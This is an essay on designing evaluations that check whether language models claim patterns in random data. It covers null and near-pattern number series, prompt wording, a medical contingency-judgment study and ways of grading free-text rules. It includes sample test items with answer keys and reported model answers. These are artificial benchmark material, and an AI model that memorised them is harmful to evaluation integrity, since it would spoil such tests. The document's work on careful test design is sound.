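The table above suggests a rule of thumb. A rule with k free parameters can usually fit any first k terms, so only the remaining terms constrain it. For a random series of n terms from 1 to 99, the chance of an accidental fit is therefore roughly 1 in 99ⁿ⁻ᵏ. A class of 100 such rules needs two constrained terms to keep accidental fits to around 1% of random series, and a class of 10,000 needs three, so making the class a hundred times larger requires about one more term. With coin flips, each constrained term only halves the chance, so it takes between six and seven flips to reduce it as much as one number from 1 to 99 does.

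By this measure, five terms were enough for the three kinds of rule in Ishikawa and colleagues' pattern items. An arithmetic or geometric series has two parameters and a difference series has three, which leaves at least two terms that must match the rule. Fewer than one random series in 9,000 would fit any of the three by chance. But the judge accepted any explanation that did not contradict the five numbers. That class of rules is much larger and has no stated limit, so five terms are too few for it. This is why o3's interleaved progressions could count as a success.

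The same series can also need more terms when the class is larger. Ganeshan gives a formula for recurrences that compute each term from the r terms before it, with coefficients that are polynomials of degree d in the position. Such a recurrence has (r+1)(d+1) coefficients to determine, and n terms provide n − r equations. Requiring two spare equations as a check gives

n = (r+1)(d+1) + r + 2.

A geometric series (r = 1, d = 0) needs five terms. The Fibonacci series (r = 2, d = 0) needs seven. The natural numbers also need seven, because the class contains many other recurrences that also begin 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The formula gave the exact number of terms for 41 of 46 well-known sequences and was off by one for the other five.

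Sequences from real sources need more caution, because their terms are not independent random draws. The series 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 alternates for seven terms, then breaks the pattern at the eighth. Among 20,000 sequences from the encyclopedia, Ganeshan found 2,780 with a recurrence that fitted all of the first 30 terms, and 1,887 others with one that fitted an opening stretch and later failed. So about 40% of the sequences that seemed to have a recurrence had none that fitted all 30 terms. (The 90% failure rate in his abstract is the share of the 1,887 for which he found no recurrence even with 40 or more terms.) A designer who uses real sequences should therefore measure the rate of accidental fits directly, since the rate calculated for random draws may be far too low.

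Pattern items also have to be long enough, because a short one may have more than one reasonable answer. Hernández-Orallo requires every item to be "unquestionable", meaning that no rule of similar length fits the visible terms and predicts a different continuation. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail this test. If the nth letter appears n times, the next letter is c, but if every letter after a appears twice, it is d. Such an item can be fixed by showing more terms until no competing rule of similar length fits. Of 107 valid sequences in his test, between 71 and 80 passed, depending on which of three small language models he used to measure the length of the rules. A sequence that passed could still be questionable if the search missed a competing rule.

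Longer series make the randomness of null items easier to see, and the test would be too easy if every null item looked obviously random. For a class of about 100 rules like the interleaved one, six terms are a reasonable compromise, since only about one random series in 400 would fit a rule by chance. A designer who prefers five terms can instead limit the class to rules with at most three parameters, as long as the judge applies the same limit.

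## Building null items and the pattern items to match them

Once the designer has fixed the hypothesis class and the length of the series, a program can generate pattern items from the rules in the class and null items that match them in length, range, growth and format. It then searches every null item for a rule in the class that fits by accident, and discards or relabels any item where it finds one.

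If the null items do not match the pattern items, a program can tell them apart without looking for a rule. In Ishikawa and colleagues' test, every arithmetic and difference series rises, and every geometric series either rises or contains a negative number. The random series contain only positive numbers, and the researchers excluded any that rose throughout, to keep them separate from the random-increasing series. A program could therefore get all 262 pattern items and all 100 random series right by answering "rule" whenever a series rises throughout or contains a negative number, and "no pattern" otherwise.

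This program fails on the random-increasing series, and the language models also did worse on them. With the random-allowing prompt, the five models gave the null answer to 75.8% of the random series but only 36.4% of the random-increasing ones. Part of the drop came from true rules, such as "each number is larger than the last", which the judge accepted. But Llama 3.3's null answers fell from 86 to 17, and the judge accepted only 3 of the rules it gave instead. The other 80 contradicted the numbers. How often a model invents rules therefore depends heavily on how much the null items look like pattern items.

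The random-increasing series have their own cue, the first term. It ranges from 2 to 18, while every pattern item starts from 1 to 9, so a first term above 9 identifies about half of these series as null items. The models in the study could not have learned this cue because each prompt showed a single series, but a model trained on such items could.

### Four ways to make a null item

| Method | What it destroys | Cue it leaves | Shortcut it rewards |
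|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random draws | Every relation between terms, including direction | Large jumps up and down | Calling every series that rises and falls random |
| Draws under a constraint, such as "always increasing" | The relation between the gaps | Uneven gaps | Calling every series with unequal gaps random |
| Shuffled pattern items | The order of the terms | The numbers, which still belong together | Calling every series that is out of order random |
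| Randomly reassigned labels | The link between cases and labels | None in the cases or the labels alone | Calling every item with an exception to a simple rule random |

Suitable pattern items can block most of these shortcuts. The difference series 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 has unequal gaps but follows a rule, so it catches a model that treats unequal gaps as proof of randomness. Pattern items that go up and down catch a model that treats changes in direction as proof of randomness.

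Shuffling a pattern item keeps exactly the same numbers, but the result is null only if the hypothesis class is limited to rules about order. For example, 10, 8, 12, 9, 11 can be described as "the numbers from 8 to 12 in mixed order", which takes about 16 bits, against 33 for a plain list. Shuffled series also fit other rules more often than independent draws do. Of the 120 orders of these five numbers, 16 (13%) have evenly spaced first, third and fifth terms, and so fit o3's rule of two interleaved progressions, compared with 1 in 198 for independent draws.

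Reassigning labels works for items that consist of labelled cases, such as eight numbers marked "yes" if they are even and "no" if they are odd. The designer keeps the numbers and shuffles the labels at random (a column of a data table can be shuffled the same way). In short items, the shuffled labels can still partly follow the old rule. With four even and four odd numbers, there are 70 ways to assign the labels. One restores the rule, one exactly reverses it, and another 16 match the rule on six of the eight numbers, enough for a model to answer "mostly the even ones". With six even and six odd numbers, there are 924 ways, so a shuffle rarely restores or reverses the rule exactly.

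### Searching for accidental fits

The search program tests each null item against each kind of rule in the class. To test for an arithmetic series, it checks whether all the gaps are equal. For a difference series, it checks whether the gaps change by a fixed amount. For interleaved progressions, it checks the odd and even positions separately.

Matching makes this search more important, because the chance of an accidental fit calculated for independent draws no longer applies. Take the arithmetic series 7, 15, 23, 31, 39. A closely matched null item would also rise from 7 to 39, with three random numbers in between, and there are 4,495 such series. The interleaved rule requires only that the middle term be 23, which is true of 225 of them, or 5%. That is about ten times the rate for independent draws. With a sixth term, the same rule fits fewer than 1 in 1,500 series.

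If the visible terms of a null item happen to fit a rule, discarding the item is safer than relabelling it as a pattern item. Its held-out terms were generated at random, so they will almost certainly contradict the rule, and a model that found the rule would get them wrong.

### Near-pattern items need a key

Whether a series with one term off by one still has an exact rule depends on the class and on which term the designer changes. In 8, 10, 10, 11, 12, the odd positions hold 8, 10, 12 and the even positions hold 10, 11, so two interleaved progressions fit the series exactly. The same is true of any five-term arithmetic series with a changed second or fourth term. This may be one reason why Ishikawa and colleagues found, on the near-pattern series, comparable numbers of correct explanations that matched the generating rule and correct explanations that did not. With six terms, changing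 any one term breaks the interleaved rule.

A designer can also disturb every term by adding a random whole number between −k and k. Describing the noise takes log₂(2k + 1) bits per term. For one of the study's five-term arithmetic series, the full description takes 17 bits when k is 1, compared with 33 bits for the plain list. It takes 25 bits when k is 4. When k is 13 there is no saving, so the item becomes a null item. Testing a model at several noise levels shows where it stops claiming a rule.

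Item length can be varied in the same way. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 sequences of coin flips that repeated a short pattern and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced them. As the sequence grew, the model switched sharply from confidently answering "random" to confidently answering "non-random". Newer models may switch at other lengths, but a test whose items are all the same length could miss the switch.

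The designer has to decide before seeing any answers whether the correct reply to a near-pattern item is "a rule with one exception", "no rule", or either, because choosing the key afterwards could make the same answers look good or bad. When the prompt allowed "random" as an answer, for instance, o4-mini's score on the quasi-difference series depended mostly on whether "random" counted as correct. A principled way to choose the key is by description length, which means checking how much shorter the item's description becomes when it uses the rule and its exception. If the saving is large, the correct answer is the rule. If there is no saving, it is "no rule", and in between, either answer can be accepted.

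### Why a language model should not write the random items

A designer who uses a language model to write test items may also ask it for the random series. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) examined what models return when asked for a random integer. The study covered 18 lines of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ansari calculated the probability of each answer directly from the model's token probabilities, which avoided sampling error.

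For numbers up to 100, the models tuned to follow instructions almost never gave 1, 100 or a multiple of 10. Most gave odd numbers more often than even ones, and 42 was the top answer for more models than any other number. For numbers up to 30, Gemma 3 4B put nearly all its probability on 17. In all 15 pairs that Ansari could compare, the tuned model's distribution was further from uniform than the untuned model's. A seeded random number generator from the Python library NumPy passed the same check.

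Forbidding a model's favourite number shifts its preference to another number. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model picked 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, doesn't remove the bias either. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that the effect remained significant even at very high temperatures.

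These habits would make null items recognizable. About 38% of random series of five numbers from 1 to 99 contain a multiple of 10, but hardly any would if a model of this kind picked the numbers one at a time.

Asking a model for a whole series at once can improve the frequencies of the values but introduce a pattern in their order. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write long lists of random digits and found that the values could repeat every ten places. When they asked for one digit at a time and showed the model its earlier choices, it tended to jump away from the last one. A null item made either way may contain a real pattern, and a model that correctly reported it would be marked wrong.

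The problem persists in newer and larger models. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. When a model wrote 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median pass rate was 7%, or one distribution in 15. When each of the 1,000 numbers came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models passed none. A sample of 1,000 exposes biases too small to matter in a five-term series, but some of the biases were large. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote multiple-choice questions, it put the correct answer in position C 54.6% of the time and in position A 4.5%, despite an instruction to spread the answers evenly. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to pick one of four servers with equal probability, and it chose one of them only about once in a thousand calls. A model should therefore not choose the order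 of items or answer options either.

Most work on coin flips concerns older models. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 and others, and found that over 94% of the models' sequences began with heads. Most models switched between heads and tails about five times in eight flips, even at high temperatures, while a fair coin averages 3.5. People also switch too often, but less than these models do. The researchers recommend using an external random number generator.

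A language model can still write the program that generates the items, but the designer should supply the seed. Gu and colleagues found that the Gemini models' code typically set no seed, and the environment that ran it then behaved deterministically. Seeds that the models picked themselves were also biased.

### Proportions, seeds and audits

If every item goes to the model in a separate conversation, the model cannot learn from the test how common null items are. The proportion matters more when the model sees many items together or a developer trains on them, because the best response criterion depends on how often a rule is present. Equal numbers of pattern and null items are a sensible default, since they make the two scores about equally precise. (The precision a test needs determines how many.)

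Every model in a comparison should get the same items, but a published set may end up in the training data of later models. Anyone with the generating program can make a fresh set of the same kind by using a new seed. The designer should publish the program, the seed and the library version, because a written description can be ambiguous. For example, Ishikawa and colleagues' text excludes a ratio of −1 from the geometric series, but their table includes it. If all 81 series are different, the table must be right, because there are only 72 combinations of ratio and first term without −1.

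Even carefully generated items can have wrong answer keys. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) looks for them in the pattern of models' answers. If the models that do best overall tend to get a question wrong, the question may be faulty and is flagged for an expert to check. A language model can save the expert time by reviewing the question first and giving its reasons. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had real faults. Such faults can greatly affect a model's ranking. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after a revision of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

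This method assumes that all the questions measure one ability, and a test with null items violates that assumption. A model that readily claims to see a rule will do well on pattern items and badly on null ones, so sound null items could look faulty because the models that get them right tend to have lower total scores. The designer should run the check separately on each kind of item. The check also needs many models, and it can't assess items that every model gets right, such as the 81 arithmetic series.

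### A set of 200 items

Suppose the hypothesis class contains arithmetic series, difference series and pairs of interleaved arithmetic series. For each item, the designer gives the model six terms, all between 1 and 99, and holds back two more. The set has 80 pattern items, 80 null items and 40 near-pattern items.

| Kind | Example | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7, 15, 23, 31, 39, 47 | Add 8 |
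| Its null partner | 7, 11, 24, 30, 33, 47 | No rule |
| Difference | 4, 7, 12, 19, 28, 39 | Gaps grow by 2 |
| Its null partner | 4, 13, 15, 22, 36, 39 | No rule |
| Interleaved | 20, 61, 27, 58, 34, 55 | Add 7; subtract 3 |
| Its null partner | 20, 49, 38, 60, 25, 55 | No rule |
| One exception | 6, 15, 24, 32, 42, 51 | Add 9, except at the fourth term |
| Noise of up to 5 | 12, 13, 26, 38, 39, 49 | Either |

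The program first generates 20 arithmetic, 20 difference and 40 interleaved series. The interleaved ones all go up and down, so half of the pattern items rise throughout and half do not. The arithmetic series have steps of 5 to 9, because smaller steps leave too little room for a null partner. (Only 9, 10 and 11 lie between 8 and 12, so a rising partner for 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 would be the same series.)

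Each pattern item then gets one null partner. The program keeps the first, sixth and eighth terms, redraws the others within the same range, and accepts a draw only if it rises and falls in the same places as the pattern item. For the first arithmetic series in the table, there are 82,251 ways to fill the four places between 7 and 47. The fit search would reject 60 of them, or about 1 in 1,400, so most sets of this size will lose no items. The search also rejects null items one unit away from an arithmetic or difference series, because they would be near-pattern items.

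For the near-pattern items, the program takes 40 new arithmetic series. It changes one term by one unit in 20 of them and adds noise of up to 5 to every term in the other 20, redrawing any noise that takes a term below 1. The designer then fixes the keys, records the seed and has the generator put the 200 items in random order.

Before testing any language model, the designer checks the matching by running a few simple programs on the items. If a program that ignores the relations between terms does well on both the pattern items and the null items, the matching has failed. A program that reports a rule whenever a series rises gets 40 of the 80 pattern items and 40 of the 80 null items right, which is no better than chance. One that reports a rule only when all the gaps between terms are equal gets every null item right but only 20 of the pattern items.

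After the first models have answered, the designer reads every rule they gave that fits the six visible terms of its null item. If any of these rules belongs to the hypothesis class, the fit search has a bug. The designer then fixes the search, reruns it on all the null items, and draws a new null item for each pattern item that has lost its partner.

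## Wording the question and offering a null answer

The same 200 items can produce very different results depending on how the question is worded. Ishikawa and colleagues' original prompt began "Please explain the regularity in the following number series". The words "the regularity" presuppose that the series has one, just as "Where did you park the car?" presupposes that the listener came by car. Denying the sentence doesn't remove the presupposition. "I can't explain the regularity" still implies that there is one, so a model has to reject part of the question to give the null answer.

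When a question assumes that a rule exists, a person might invent one because they trust the asker. So if a model gives a false rule in answer to such a question, that is evidence of both how it handles a false assumption and how well it checks numbers.

### Three wordings

| Wording | Example | What the answers to null items measure |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposing | "Explain the regularity in this series." | Whether the model corrects a false assumption unprompted |
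| Neutral | "Does this series follow a rule? Explain your answer." | What the model does when yes and no are equally direct answers |
| Explicit offer | "Explain the regularity in this series. If you find none, you may answer 'no pattern'." | Whether the model can recognise a null item once it has permission to say so |

The random-allowing prompt belongs in the third row because it kept the presupposing instruction and added an offer of a null answer. Ishikawa and colleagues did not try a neutral question, so nobody knows how much of the rise in null answers on random series would have come from removing the presupposition alone. They also rephrased the instruction about not listing the numbers, which probably made little difference, but a cleaner comparison would change only one thing.

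An explicit offer has a bias of its own, because it suggests that some of the series are random and gives the model an easy way out of a hard item. Under the original prompt, the five models gave 1,310 answers to near-pattern series and never once called a series random. With the offer, they did so 178 times, although every one of these series was one unit away from a simple rule. (A prompt can also shift the answers by announcing what each kind of mistake costs, or by stating the expected result, as the instructions to the two vitamin D agents did.)

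Which wording matters more depends on how the model is used. Someone who pastes in a column of sales figures and asks "What's the trend?" presupposes that there is one, so results from the first wording better predict the answer they will get. A developer who controls the prompt needs to know whether adding one sentence would fix the problem, which the third wording tests.

On the random series, offering a null answer was almost enough to stop Llama 3.3 from stating false rules, but it helped Gemini much less. A designer should therefore run the test with and without the offer and report the difference for both pattern items and null items, since an offer that stops a model from stating false rules may also stop it from stating true ones.

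The report should also give the number of items that changed in each direction. Gemini's null answers rose from 17 to 30. If it kept the 17 and added 13, all the changes went one way, and chance would produce that about once in 4,000 tries. If the 30 null answers were all for different series from the original 17, then 30 items changed one way and 17 the other, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The published totals fit both cases. Running one wording twice gives a baseline, because some answers change even with the same prompt.

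### A prompt that forbids the right answer

Some prompts presuppose a rule and also forbid the model from expressing doubt. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on transcripts of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack with hidden rules added. The prompt stated that the rule in each transcript was consistent and told the model not to include "uncertainty statements" such as "perhaps". The answer had to follow the words "Induced Rule:".

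The prompt was accurate because every transcript had rules. If a designer reused it with null items, a model could answer correctly only by breaking the instructions. "There is no rule" does not fit the output line, and "I cannot tell" breaks the ban on uncertainty. The prompt also prohibited speculation beyond the examples, so its instructions would conflict on a null item.

The ban can also exclude the most accurate answer when a rule exists. In the chess task, one possible rule lets a piece move any number of squares diagonally, and another makes it move exactly two. Each piece appears at least three times in a transcript. If a piece moves two squares diagonally every time, both rules fit, and the best answer is that the second is more likely.

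Jin and colleagues sorted the failures of three reasoning models and found that 11% to 26% of them, depending on the model and the game, were rules with no support in the transcript. Because the format required a rule every time, the study cannot show how many of these rules the models would have withheld if allowed. Removing the ban and changing the output line to "Rule, 'no pattern' or 'cannot tell'" would make the prompt usable with null items.

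### Answer formats

| Format | Where the null answer appears | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | The model has to volunteer it | Closest to ordinary use | Ambiguous replies that someone has to grade |
| Yes or no, then the rule | "No" | Gives the false-rule rate without grading the rules | The model may commit itself before checking |
| Multiple choice with "none of these" | One of several options | Simple scoring | The options supply the rules |
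| Scale from 0 to 100 | At one end | Records degrees of belief | No clear boundary between a null answer and a low score |
| "Rule", "no pattern" or "cannot tell" | A separate option | Distinguishes the null answer from abstention | Needs some items for which "cannot tell" is correct |

A null answer can be hard to tell from an abstention in free text, and a length limit makes this problem worse. Ishikawa and colleagues allowed one sentence, so a model that does no hidden reasoning has little room to propose a rule, test it and withdraw it.

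The yes-or-no format has a similar weakness. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so if "yes" comes first, a rule has to follow, even if the model can't find one that fits. Letting the model work on the series before it answers avoids this.

Multiple choice tests a narrower skill, because the model only has to check the listed rules against the numbers. If the options are three false rules and "none of these", a model that guesses at random will pick a false rule 75% of the time. A model could also choose "none of these" after inferring some fourth rule, so that option isn't quite a null answer. "The series has no rule" is a better label, but it has to appear with the pattern items too, or its presence will identify the null items.

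A forced choice with no null option is even worse, because no single answer to a null item can be right. In Mai and colleagues' teammate task, both communities had the same proportion of good deeds (18 of 26 and 9 of 13). But someone who initially considers every proportion equally likely would estimate 67.9% for the larger community and 66.7% for the smaller. That person would be correct to choose the larger community every time, although the study counts this as an illusion.

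The results also varied with the story. In a second task with the same structure, about investing in one of two companies, GPT-5.2 chose the smaller option 43% of the time, compared with 12% in the teammate task. For Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 66% and 11%. A researcher who tests only one story could easily mistake an effect of that story for a general tendency.

For the number series, the format in the last row of the table is the best default. The prompt could let the model work through the series before answering with a rule, "no pattern" or "cannot tell". It should define the last two answers, for example as "I checked and found no rule" and "there are too few numbers to decide". A few two-term series, such as 3, 5, can test whether the model uses these answers properly. The prompt should also state whether a rule may have exceptions, because the answer key for some near-pattern items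 requires a rule with an exception. Listing the hypothesis class in the prompt makes "no pattern" a precise claim but also tells the model where to look, so the report should state whether the prompt listed it.

### The contingency-judgment study

A study of medical judgments shows how much can depend on the format. Psychologists use the contingency judgment task to study the illusion of causality, the belief that one thing causes another when the evidence doesn't support it. Participants typically see 20 to 100 cases, each with or without a possible cause and with or without an outcome, and then rate how effective the cause is. In a null contingency, the outcome is equally common with and without the possible cause. If 40% of patients recover with a pill and 40% without it, the records provide no evidence that the pill works.

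In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 null-contingency scenarios, ten for each of 100 pairs of treatments and illnesses. Some pairs had invented names ("Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn disorder"), some had placeholders ("Medicine Y" for "Disease X"), some used treatments from alternative medicine, and some used established treatments, such as paracetamol for fever. Each scenario listed 20 to 100 patients and recorded whether each took the treatment and whether they recovered.

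The prompt cast the model as a doctor or a medical researcher and asked to what extent the treatment was effective. The model had to reply with only a number from 0 to 100, where 0 meant "non-effective", 50 "quite effective" and 100 "totally effective". The researchers counted only 0 as correct and ran each scenario ten times at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Median score | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 0% |
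| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 20.5% |

Runs at temperature 0 and at the default temperature gave similar results. All three models date from 2024 and newer ones have long since replaced them, so the scores are not a guide to current systems.

The paper is not entirely consistent about these figures. Its summary table gives Gemini a median of 50, and the tables for temperatures 0 and 1 are identical, which looks like a copying error. Replies are normally whole numbers, so the median of 75.7 was probably calculated from each scenario's average over ten runs. If the zeros were counted in the same way, a scenario would count as zero only when all ten replies were 0. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the test, gives higher shares of zeros, 12.1% for Claude and 28.5% for Gemini,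 and its averages match those of the single run at default temperature.

### Does the study show that the models saw a cause?

Carro and colleagues conclude that all three models systematically inferred causal relationships without justification. They take this as support for the view that language models reproduce causal language without understanding it.

Their statistical test is weaker support than it looks. It rejected the hypothesis that each model's scores centred on 0, but the scale has no negative values, so errors can only raise the scores. The test would also have rejected that hypothesis for a model that answered 0 in 990 scenarios and 5 in the other ten, with a p-value just under 0.001. Their case therefore depends on the size of the scores.

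The researchers note that models may avoid extreme values on a scale. The correct answer on this scale is an extreme value, so a model that avoids them would appear to see a cause in every case. This could explain a score of 5 or 10, and a preference for the middle could explain Claude's median of 50. Neither habit explains GPT-4o-mini's 75.7.

Uncertainty could also explain a score above 0. In the paper's printed scenario, 13 of the 26 treated patients recovered, as did 3 of the 6 untreated ones. With so few untreated patients, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in recovery rates runs from roughly −44 to +44 percentage points. The best estimate is zero, but "cannot tell" would be a reasonable answer, which the scale doesn't allow. Even so, uncertainty justifies only a small score. If every recovery rate is equally likely beforehand and harmful treatments count as 0, the expected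 benefit is about 8 points out of 100.

A doctor also knows things that are not in the records, but such knowledge cannot be the main explanation for the models' scores, because they scored invented and placeholder treatments slightly higher than real ones, if anything. Prior beliefs do affect conclusions when samples are finite, as *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) points out. For example, a doctor who has seen paracetamol work would not abandon that belief after 32 patients.

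The most serious gap is that no scenario contained a real effect. If GPT-4o-mini gave 75 to useless treatments and 95 to effective ones, it could tell them apart but used the scale badly. If it gave both 75, it was ignoring the difference between treated and untreated patients. A study with only null items can't distinguish these cases. The claim about understanding is also weakened because people don't do this task perfectly either, and the researchers ran no human comparison.

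The wording may have raised the scores. "To what extent" presupposes some effect, much as "the regularity" does, and the prompts for the invented and placeholder treatments included the claim that the medicine could resolve the crisis immediately. The models also had no chance to explain or check their answers. In the later study by Mai and colleagues, asking models to reason step by step in the teammate task reduced the average gap between models and people from 31 to 20 percentage points.

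In the earlier report, the same three models also wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about spurious correlations, in the role of a journalist. GPT-4o-mini made a causal claim in 35.4% of its headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and Claude in 17.5%. A previous study had found this kind of exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. GPT-4o-mini never gave a score of 0, yet it avoided causal claims in almost two-thirds of its headlines. The tasks are not equivalent, since a headline writer can copy the cautious wording of an abstract. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat the scale as a measure of what the models would write in free text.

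This leaves the narrower finding that, in this format, three models from 2024 usually scored useless treatments as "quite effective" or close to it. GPT-4o-mini's scores were too high for any of the innocent explanations to account for.

### Later tests and a better design

No one seems to have repeated the medical test on newer models. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on 11 causal judgment tasks. These tasks concern two causes of a single effect, so they do not test whether a model can recognise that there is no cause.

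Mai and colleagues' rating task is closer, and it includes the comparisons that the medical study lacks. On its scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.2 averaged 2.55 when the evidence was against a connection, 6.24 when it was ambiguous, and 6.98 when direct evidence supported one. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 2.67, 4.58 and 6.70. The two models had almost the same lowest and highest averages, so the gap between their middle scores reflects a real difference in how they treated ambiguous evidence. GPT-5.2's rating for ambiguous evidence was 83% of the way from its lowest average to its highest, and Qwen's was 47%. The ambiguous stories are not null items, but the same method would work for useless treatments.

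A better medical test would include helpful and harmful treatments and vary how many patients recover overall. The table shows four scenarios, each with 20 treated and 20 untreated patients, and the scores that three imaginary models would give.

| Scenario | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without | Always picks the middle | Reports the share of treated patients who recovered | Uses 50 to mean "no difference" |
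|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, half recover | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| No effect, most recover | 16 | 16 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Helpful | 16 | 4 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Harmful | 4 | 16 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

All three models give the same score in the first scenario, although only the third compares treated patients with untreated ones. The scenario Carro and colleagues print is of this kind. The second scenario shows which model uses only the treated patients, and the last two show which one always gives the middle score.

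The order of the patients should also be random. In the printed scenario, the first 13 patients all took the medicine and recovered, and Carro and colleagues suspect that starting this way could raise the scores.

Moving the null answer to the middle of a scale from −100 (harmful) to 100 (helpful) does not solve the problem by itself, because a model that always picks the middle would get every null item right. Unless the size of the effect matters, it is simpler to ask whether treated patients recovered more often, less often or equally often, and to offer "cannot tell" as a fourth answer.

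## Scoring explanations given in free text

An explanation can be wrong about the data and still be useful. When Ishikawa and colleagues tried out their grading method on 21 answers to four extra series, o3 had described 4, 13, 22, 32, 40 as a series that adds 9 each time. The fourth term contradicts this, because 22 plus 9 is 31. But the series is an arithmetic one with its fourth term raised by one, so o3's rule identifies where the numbers came from and correctly predicts 49 as the next term. A single grade of "incorrect" hides this, and a single grade of "correct" can hide just as much. It is better to ask five separate questions:

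1. Does the answer state a rule, deny that there is one, or abstain?
2. Does the rule fit every number shown?
3. Does the rule exclude anything, or would a rule of the same form fit any series of this length?
4. Does the rule predict the held-out terms?
5. Is the rule equivalent to the one that generated the series?

The false-rule rate depends only on the answers to question 1 on null items, and the contradicted-rule rate depends only on the answers to question 2. The table applies questions 2, 3 and 4 to five of the 21 answers, all of which state a rule.

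| Series | Rule stated | Fits all five terms? | Could a rule of this form fail to fit? | Next term it predicts | Next term under the generating rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 14, 29, 50, 77 | Three times the square of the position, plus two | Yes | Yes | 110 | 110 |
| 4, 13, 22, 32, 40 | Add 9 each time | No | Yes | 49 | 49 |
| 4, 13, 22, 32, 40 | Add 9, 9, 10 and 8, then repeat | Yes | No | 49 | 49 |
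| 4, 13, 22, 32, 40 | Add amounts from a repeating four-step cycle | Yes | No | 49 | 49 |
| 85, 1, 3, 34, 1 | After 85, repeat the first, fourth and ninth Fibonacci numbers | Yes | Yes | 3 | Any number from 1 to 99 |

Question 5 depends on what counts as equivalent, as the rule in the top row shows. The generator started at 5 and added 9, then 15, then 21, increasing the gap by 6 each time. The formula 3n² + 2 gives the same number at every step. Ishikawa and colleagues nevertheless marked it as a correct explanation that does not match the generating rule, while all five candidate judge models marked it as matching. The judge models' label is more defensible, because two rules should count as equivalent if they always produce the same series, however they are written. By that definition, the rule in the top row is the only one in the table that is equivalent to its generating rule.

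To confirm that an explanation fits the whole sequence, a grader has to check it against every number. For the sequence 85, 1, 3, 34, 1, the model o4-mini proposed adding the digits of 85 to get 13, splitting this into 1 and 3, and then writing their product and their sum side by side to get 34. A grader who checked only the first four terms would accept this rule, but the digits of 34 add up to 7 and the fifth term is 1.

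### Rules that cannot fail

Gemini's answer for the series 4, 13, 22, 32, 40 was that each new term comes from "adding an amount from a repeating four-step cycle". Five numbers have only four gaps between them, so the cycle never has to repeat, and the rule fits any five numbers, including 54, 1, 78, 7, 49. Ishikawa and colleagues still marked the answer as correct because they accepted any description that did not contradict the numbers.

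A vacuous rule like this one can look precise if the model fills in the numbers. O4-mini gave the same cycle with its amounts, as 9, 9, 10 and 8. Almost no other series fits those particular amounts, but o4-mini could have read them off any series it was shown. The rule takes as many numbers to state as the series contains, so it saves nothing in description length. A grader should therefore leave the amounts open and ask how many random series a rule of that form would fit:

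| Form of rule | Random series of five numbers from 1 to 99 that fit |
|---|---|
| The gaps repeat every four steps | All |
| After the first term, three numbers repeat | 1 in 99 |
| The gaps grow by a fixed amount | At most 1 in 9,801 |

A vaguely worded explanation can still rule out most series. For 5, 14, 29, 50, 77, Gemini said only that the gaps increase by a fixed value, without giving the value. This answer contains no more numbers than the four-step cycle does, but almost no other series fits it.

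The four-step cycle predicts later terms, since it requires the fifth gap to equal the first, so held-out terms can test it even though the visible terms cannot. On this near-pattern series, however, two held-out terms would not be enough to show that the cycle is wrong. Its four steps add up to 36, the same as four steps of 9, so it correctly predicts 49 and 58 and first fails at the eighth term, where it gives 68 instead of 67. For 2, 11, 20, 32, 44, Llama 3.3 gave the rule that the series adds 9 twice, then 12 twice, and so on. This fits all five terms and predicts 59 as the sixth. If the series is a difference series whose third term should have been 21, the sixth term is 57, and the rule fails at the first held-out term.

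### Four ways to grade

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human grading | Deciding what an ambiguous answer means | It is slow, and graders may disagree |
| Judge model | Sorting thousands of answers into rules, null answers and abstentions | Its errors are unknown until someone measures them |
| Running the rule as code | Checking whether a rule fits, excludes and predicts | The translation into code can change the rule |
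| Predicting held-out data | Testing whether a rule holds beyond the data shown | A wrong rule can predict correctly |

Human graders are most useful for explanations that can be read two ways. GPT-4.1 described the terms of 20, 30, 33, 41, 51 as alternately increasing "by 10 and then by 3 or 8 in succession". This rule fits if the gaps cycle through 10, 3 and 8, but not if every other gap has to be 10, because the third gap is 8. Ishikawa and colleagues accepted the explanation. A program could not have chosen between the two readings, and a judge model might choose differently each time.

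Once the meaning of an explanation is clear, running its rule as code is more reliable than asking anyone to check the arithmetic. The test designer has a language model translate the explanation into a short program, runs the program, and compares its output with the series. The translating model should see the explanation but not the series, because otherwise it can correct a wrong rule or fill in what a vague one leaves out. If the explanation is only "a repeating four-step cycle", the translating model would have to reply that the amounts are missing.

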